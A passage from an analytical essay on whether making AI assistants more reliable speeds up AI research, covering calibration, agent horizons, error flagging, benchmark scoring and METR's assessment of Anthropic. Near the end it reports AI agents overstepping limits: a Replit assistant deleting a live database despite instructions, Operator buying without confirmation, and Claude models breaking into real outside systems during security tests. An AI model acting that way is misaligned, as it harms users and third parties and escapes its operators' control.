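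Training experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers know what they changed. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines on-policy distillation, a common method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra help, such as the correct answer. The copy's confidence is justified because it has the answer. The model learns that confidence along with the reasoning, but it doesn't have the answer when it is in use.

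With one version of the method, the small open model Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, while its average confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Its overconfidence shrank from 59 points to 48, but only because accuracy rose more than confidence. In a test of tool use, the same training left its overconfidence at 32 points.

Zhang and colleagues then changed only the confidence that the model learned to state, replacing it with the share of the model's own attempts that had succeeded. With a stronger version of distillation, this lowered the model's confidence on the science questions from 94% to 77%, while its accuracy barely moved, from about 81% to about 80%. With the first version, the change left the model underconfident, at 38% confidence and about 50% accuracy.

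Calibration can therefore improve without greater capability, which matters to anyone who wants to improve assistants without making agents more autonomous. Consistency is harder to separate from capability. If an agent goes from solving certain tasks half the time to solving them every time, its average accuracy rises, and so does the amount of work it can do alone.

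## The case that reliability work for assistants speeds up AI in general

Because greater consistency makes an assistant more pleasant to use and also lets an agent do more work alone, one can build a causal chain that runs from users' complaints to faster AI research:

1. People who use assistants want fewer errors.
2. AI companies train the model to make fewer, and their agents run on the same model.
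3. Agents can then work for longer without supervision.
4. Customers hand more work to agents and pay for it.
5. That revenue, and the prospect of more, pays for more computing power.
6. AI companies use the better agents in their own research, so new models improve faster.

No one appears to have published a defense of the whole argument. Different writers defend parts of it, often for reasons that have little to do with assistants.

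"Speeding up AI" can also mean several things. Deployment speeds up when customers hand more work to AI, investment when companies buy more computing power, and research when models improve faster. Each can happen without the others. A bank could give agents far more work without speeding up the development of the next model, and an AI company could speed up its research with an agent it never sells.

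### What halving the error rate is worth

Suppose a new model gets one step in 200 wrong instead of one in 100. A programmer who reads every step of the 200-step billing job now corrects one mistake on average instead of two. If the programmer leaves the model to work alone, its 90% horizon rises from about 10 steps to 21, and its chance of getting all 200 steps right rises from 13% to 37%.

Errors have halved in both cases, but they take up different amounts of the programmer's time. If reading a step takes 30 seconds and correcting a mistake takes ten minutes, the job takes 120 minutes with the old model, including 100 minutes of reading. The new model saves ten minutes, and even a perfect one would save only twenty if the programmer still read every step.

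The programmer can save much more time by not reading. Suppose a mistake that isn't caught immediately takes 75 minutes longer to fix than one that is. The table shows the average time the programmer spends on the job.

| Step error rate | Programmer reads every step | Programmer reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 0.5% | 110 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 0.1% | 102 minutes | 17 minutes |

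Reading the assistant's output is worth the programmer's time when the error rate is 1%, but not when it falls to 0.5%. Once the programmer stops reading, the assistant has become an agent, even though no one has released a new product.

The example uses the simple compounding formula, with independent errors and no repairs, and assumes the programmer catches every mistake. In practice, people miss some. If the programmer misses one mistake in ten, the new model saves 17.5 minutes of supervised work instead of ten, because fewer mistakes slip through. Where a missed mistake could do serious harm, as when a doctor asks an assistant about a dose, fewer errors could matter a great deal even if people always keep checking.

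The example also assumes that the errors users complain about are the ones that stop agents from completing tasks. Training that stops a chatbot from inventing references might do little to make a model more reliable at editing billing software.

### Why assistants tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to the time people spend checking an AI's work. Under this rule, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. The program's owner therefore gains more by removing the overseer as the program improves.

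Gwern's most detailed example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, people had become the less reliable part of the team, and their mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

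Gwern also expects the change to happen gradually within a single product, because the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Anthropic's users seem to behave roughly this way, approving 97% of permission requests.

Gwern also argues that a system able to act can reach better answers than one that only responds to what it receives, because it can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think. It can also choose only to answer, so with enough training it should be at least as good as a pure tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more simply that companies build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense.

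These arguments make the move from assistants to agents likely, but they weaken the claim that work on assistants causes it. If customers want agents for their own sake, companies have a reason to fund work on agents' reliability directly. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change. Longer horizons may not overcome that caution. When METR published a new record in May 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) doubted that it alone would persuade American companies to hand over control (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

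### Side effects of making AI safer

AI safety researchers have worried for years that their own work makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such effects "capabilities externalities". A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure by improving only the property it is meant to measure, or by making the whole model more capable. Greater capability can help or harm safety, so it is unclear whether the second approach makes the world any safer.

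Two of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples come close to reliability for assistants. Some researchers treat learning what users prefer as a safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that "users prefer smarter models", so training on those preferences can simply make a model more capable. Another such goal is truthfulness, which can mean accuracy, calibration or honesty. Higher accuracy clearly adds to general capability, so they advise anyone who wants a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty instead.

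This distinction applies to users' complaints about invented facts. A company can respond by teaching the model more facts or by teaching it to say "I don't know". Only the first response also does much for an agent working alone, so only the first clearly supports the second and third links of the chain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same arithmetic of nines to argue for reliability in systems that could cause a catastrophe, where each extra nine cuts the chance of permanent failure tenfold. They don't estimate how large any capability side effect has been.

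Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he states the objection that this work makes AI "more useful and profitable, hastening progress towards dangerous capabilities". This covers most of the argument that reliability work speeds up AI, though it concerns doing what people want in general and not the rate of errors.

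Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that the technique mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought that safety researchers contributed little to AI's progress, because there were few of them and they focused little on speeding it up. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

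Christiano also doubted that slowing AI by keeping it bad at what people want is a sensible goal. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He argued that if researchers held back RLHF, people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up abruptly when they found out. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred to approach that point gradually rather than in a late rush.

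A commenter under the post objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, which was then more than two years old. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the improvement from RLHF was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded more because it was easy to access and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

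The two disagreed about how much credit RLHF deserves, but ChatGPT attracted investment even though it was an assistant that answered one message at a time. A more dependable assistant can therefore speed up investment without any increase in how long agents can work. If so, measurements of agents' horizons would miss part of the effect of reliability work on AI progress.

### Whether longer horizons justify more spending

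Some writers argue that long tasks make further investment in larger models worthwhile. In April 2025, the blogger shash42 argued in *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* that most of the economic value lies in long tasks, where small gains in accuracy compound. The post was a reply to the many people who conclude that larger models will stop being worth the money. They reason that accuracy on short questions rises roughly with the logarithm of the data and computing power used in training, so each equal gain costs several times as much as the one before. Sinha and colleagues made a suggestion similar to shash42's later that year.

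The post first described the gain as exponential, as the abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper later did. shash42 corrected the post after the blogger nostalgebraist objected in the comments.

Whether the spending is worthwhile still depends on how much accuracy costs. Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy takes ten times as much computing power. Going from 95% to 96% then lengthens the 50% horizon from about 14 steps to 17, and going from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 to 69. Both gains are much smaller than the tenfold increase in spending. The horizon would grow faster than spending only above about 99.6% accuracy, where the assumption itself becomes doubtful, because it implies that one more tenfold increase from 99% would give a model that never makes mistakes.

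Investors can act before this is settled, and revenue growth has encouraged them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd adds that more revenue means more money for computing power.

Much of that rise could come from the faster-growing company earning a larger share of the total. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

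Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. But it grew only 47% over the previous quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before that. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year.

These totals combine agents, chat assistants and access to models that other companies build into their own products, so they don't show how much money longer horizons have brought in. They do support the link from revenue to computing power. The same securities filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No company would commit that much because of one quarter's sales, so expectations about later agents must account for a good part of it.

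### Agents in AI research

An AI company can also use its agents to build the next model, without waiting for customers to adopt them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code its typical engineer added each day was flat from 2021 to 2024. That amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level.

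That timing is the most direct evidence that longer unsupervised work helps AI research. But Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code don't necessarily mean better code. Better planning, cheaper models and new tools arrived during the same period, and any of them could have increased the amount of code.

In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, as in the Cobb-Douglas function economists often use. Total output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every standard model Kwa tried, provided a line of code is worth as much as it was before.

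That proviso matters a lot. If every result needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double the output of both. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that coding can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code is worth less. As an example of the second possibility, one commenter said the team could test more product ideas but found a good one about as often as before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

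The question is hard to settle by experiment. METR (2026) said in February that its trial probably understated how much AI speeds up software developers, because it missed some of the people and tasks that gain most from AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal access to assess whether the company's AI research and development was accelerating. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

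The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows METR's estimates as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
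| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

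METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain that estimate is. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. So far, then, the evidence does not suggest that research sped up because revenue funded bigger training runs, although revenue also pays for the compute that researchers use for experiments and for running agents.

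Readers can't check the central judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The work also mainly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings extend to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

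In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. But the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration harder to deny.

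The best public objection is that Anthropic's speed-up may be a delayed benefit of training models to reason at length, rather than an effect of coding agents. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic had no such change in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. If agents had added a second speed-up on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

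Epoch AI's analysis fits this reading fairly well. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best, although several other curves fitted about as well. In that fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. METR thinks causes other than AI help probably mattered in late 2025. The dispute is about what keeps the pace high now. METR has seen evidence on that point that its critics have not, so its estimate deserves more weight than a reading of the public scores, but giving it that weight means trusting METR's judgment.

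Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when AI help doubles the pre-AI rate of progress or the company expects it to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

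### How much of this reliability could explain

Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also comes from growth in training compute, so if that growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence either.

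These figures cover everything AI does for researchers, including suggesting ideas, writing code and explaining results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Much of the speed-up therefore seems to come from work that people still direct or check. This counts against the claim that long unsupervised work is what matters, but it strengthens the link between assistants and AI research, because an assistant that makes fewer errors can save a researcher time without becoming an agent.

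Nobody has separated the effect of fewer errors from that of better planning or wider knowledge, or isolated the effect of the reliability work that companies did for assistant users. By a rough calculation using Cotra's model, if this reliability work made Anthropic's researchers 10% faster, they would find better algorithms about 5% faster. Overall progress would speed up by about 4%, so a year's progress would arrive about two weeks sooner. The gain would be larger if the improved models then made researchers faster still, a feedback loop that Cotra thinks could become very rapid.

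## The case that the speed-up is small or can be limited

The two-week estimate assumes that the reliability work would not have happened without demand from assistant users. AI companies have other reasons to reduce errors, so the speed-up from that demand may be much smaller. Companies may also be able to choose reliability work that helps people who check the output more than it helps agents working alone. Where agents do become more reliable, they may cause less damage as well as get more done.

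### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Customers who leave agents unattended have more reason to demand reliability than assistant users do. Rabanser and colleagues write that assistants get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output, whereas reliability is "non-negotiable" for unattended workflows. They suggest that companies require agents to meet a reliability threshold before leaving testing, much as aircraft need certification before entering service. Some assistant users want less consistency. A novelist, for example, would have little use for a writing assistant that always produced the same story.

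AI companies also advertise their agents' work on long tasks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it highlighted that the model had made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

Public rankings give companies a similar incentive. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an overall score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives about 60% of the weight to work that models do as agents, such as business projects and programming tasks, and only 5% to avoiding wrong answers on questions the model can't answer correctly. A company that wanted to top this ranking would train its agents to finish more tasks even if it had no assistant users. It would also want better agents for its own research.

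This evidence shows what companies advertise and what testers measure, but not how companies decide what to train for. Revenue by product would be more direct evidence, but the published totals combine assistants and agents. Surveys don't show this either, because ordinary users and practitioners building agents both named unreliability as their main problem.

Companies also might not do all of this work on their own. Rabanser and colleagues expect unreliability to keep holding agents back unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. If they are right, companies are leaving useful work undone, and pressure from assistant users could lead them to do more of it.

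That difference depends on how much of the work other customers would have paid for. Suppose a tenth of the growth rate of agents' horizons comes from work on assistants. Without that work, a year's gains would take about 40 days longer. But if companies would have done nine-tenths of that work for agent customers anyway, the delay would be only about four days. Work on assistants could even slow agents' progress, if the researchers doing it would otherwise have been improving agents.

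This reply is weaker for the early years of assistants. When ChatGPT began to attract investment, hardly anyone was paying for agents that worked alone, so customers for agents could not have funded the same work.

An AI company could measure the effect directly by training two copies of a model, one without the data from assistant users' complaints, and comparing how long each can work unsupervised. Outsiders would have to rely on weaker signs, such as a change that assistant users want but that hardly improves a model's place in agent rankings. Teaching a model to admit doubt is a good candidate.

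### What happens when a model flags its own errors

Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong and can flag doubtful ones. It flags 80% of its errors, but also 2% of its correct steps. If a person checks every flagged step and fixes the errors, only the unflagged errors remain, which are 0.2% of all steps. The number of steps at which the chance of a remaining error reaches 50% rises from 69 to about 346, although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

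Wrong steps that the agent flags make up 0.8% of all steps, and right steps that it flags make up 1.98%, so it calls a person about every 36 steps, and seven in ten calls are false alarms. On the 200-step billing job, the programmer would get five or six calls. The chance of finishing with no silent errors would be 67%, compared with 13% for an agent without flags or checks.

Flagging steps helps the programmer far more than a modest cut in errors would. If the programmer reads only the flagged steps, the job takes about 53 minutes, compared with at least 120 before. Halving the error rate without adding flags would reduce it only to 85. However, if the programmer also needs ten minutes to get back into the job at each call, the total with flags is about 108 minutes.

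So far the gain is limited to supervised use, because someone still has to respond when the agent flags a step. But a developer can replace that person with a rule that makes the agent redo a flagged step until it produces an answer it doesn't flag. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chances of being wrong and of being flagged, about 0.21% of the answers the agent accepts will be wrong, and it will need only about 3% more attempts.

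Retries work less well when the cause of the flag is still there. An agent that can't tell which time zone a contract means will probably be just as unsure the second time. The table compares the arrangements, including two in which half of the flagged steps are flagged again after a retry.

| What happens after a flag | 50% horizon to an uncorrected error | How often the agent calls a person |
|---|---|---|
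| The model has no flags | 69 steps | Never |
| A person checks the step | 346 steps | Every 36 steps |
| The agent retries, and every retry is independent | 337 steps | Never |
| The agent retries, and calls a person if the flag returns | 341 steps | Every 72 steps |
| The agent retries, and carries on if the flag returns | 115 steps | Never |

Flagging, a feature designed for assistants, makes an agent's unsupervised horizon almost five times as long if retries are independent. If half of the flags return on retry and nobody is there to answer them, the horizon grows by only about two-thirds. Flags therefore help supervised use more when the agent lacks something only a person can supply, such as a customer's preference, but they help unsupervised agents almost as much when the error was a random slip.

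These detection rates are optimistic. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time. If a model flagged only 24% of its errors and a person checked the flags, the horizon would be about 91 steps. On one of Rabanser and colleagues' two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Random flags would hardly lengthen the horizon, though that confidence was for whole tasks, and models may judge single steps better.

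### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

Part of the problem is how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a blank or wrong answer earns zero, a student should always guess. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up with models that guess.

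Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where the task is to repair real software and a repair counts only if it passes the software's tests. An agent that stopped to ask what a vague request meant would score no better than one that broke the program.

Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers. With a required confidence of t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns on average:

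c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a mistake is nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% likely would gain half a point.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary published with the paper, shows that accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 and the newer model −4. A model that answered nothing would score 0, higher than both.

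OpenAI released a model that made about a third as many errors despite a slightly lower accuracy score. We would expect this kind of change if assistant users had an effect of their own. It isn't proof, because OpenAI also describes humility as one of its core values, and an agent doing research also needs to know which facts it lacks.

Admitting doubt can also require less ability than answering correctly. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. This fits the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues improved calibration without raising accuracy.

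### An experiment with two answers

A later version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple way to make models more cautious. Four models answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it gave no answer. The table shows the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

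| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models and a third for Claude, but it lowered accuracy for all of them. A company judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it.

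The researchers also told the models to make their best guess and had them choose the better of their two answers. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. The two answers were therefore much more useful for deciding when not to answer than for getting more questions right. This is good evidence that some reliability work favours supervised use, at least when a second attempt brings no new information. An agent that could search the web whenever its answers disagreed might gain much more.

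Telling models about a penalty did not make them cautious enough. When the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely state a required confidence level when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under stated rules may still guess in ordinary use.

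### What has changed since 2025

Some testers now penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports net scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised version with the easiest questions removed.

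These scores can hide large differences in how often models give a wrong answer instead of not answering. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, or about 69% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right.

A year earlier, Claude models had the lowest rates of this kind, while models from xAI and OpenAI led on accuracy. Such a quick reversal would be surprising if a company's customers determined how cautious its models were. Anthropic's models have also moved in both directions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

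Artificial Analysis's overall score gives only 5% weight to avoiding wrong answers, but that is enough to make guessing on the factual test lower the score. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If it declines to answer the rest, it gets 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong answers. If it always guesses, it gets 7 points for accuracy and none for avoiding wrong answers.

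Most agent tests still offer no such reward. In the business projects that Artificial Analysis uses, an agent can abandon a task it finds impossible, but the instructions forbid abandoning one just because it is difficult. A separate test of legal work is stricter about fabrication and gives no credit for a document that contains a serious false statement. Lawyers want to avoid such statements whether they read every draft or leave the writing to an agent, so the test encourages the same training for both kinds of customer.

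### Whether more reliable agents do less harm

An agent that works faster and longer can still be an improvement if it causes less damage. Among the failures Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They find that recent models break such rules less often, although incorrect charges and other mistakes with money remain common.

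Total failures can rise even as the failure rate falls, because customers hand over more work as agents improve. Suppose a firm has 5,000 similar jobs a month and gives 1,000 of them to an agent that fails 4% of the time. A reviewer catches 36 of the 40 failures, so four get through. If the agent's failure rate then falls to 1% and the firm gives it all 5,000 jobs without review, 50 failures get through.

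Whether this is worse depends on how often people failed at the other 4,000 jobs. If they failed at 2% of them, the old arrangement produced 84 failures a month, so the new one is an improvement. If they failed at only 0.5%, the old total was 24, and it has now doubled. The change reduces failures only if people failed at more than about 1.15% of the jobs.

The severity of failures can also change. Rabanser and colleagues measure the risk from rule-breaking as its frequency multiplied by the average harm it does. If violations become half as common but each does twice as much damage on average, the risk is the same. That could happen if a firm responds to better results by giving its agents access to payments or customer records.

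A more basic objection is that finishing tasks reliably is different from acting within permission. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were pursuing their assigned exercises, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the task.

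An agent that made more mistakes or gave up sooner might have done less damage in such a case. Reducing ordinary errors therefore doesn't reliably reduce this kind of harm, and could increase it by helping an agent persist in something it should not be doing. Developers have to measure and train for respect for limits separately. One test in Artificial Analysis's ranking measures it by giving an agent no credit for an office task if it breaks any of the task's rules, even if it completes everything else.

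Training agents to stay within their permissions should make each job safer. It would also remove one reason companies supervise them, so even this training could lead companies to give agents more to do alone.
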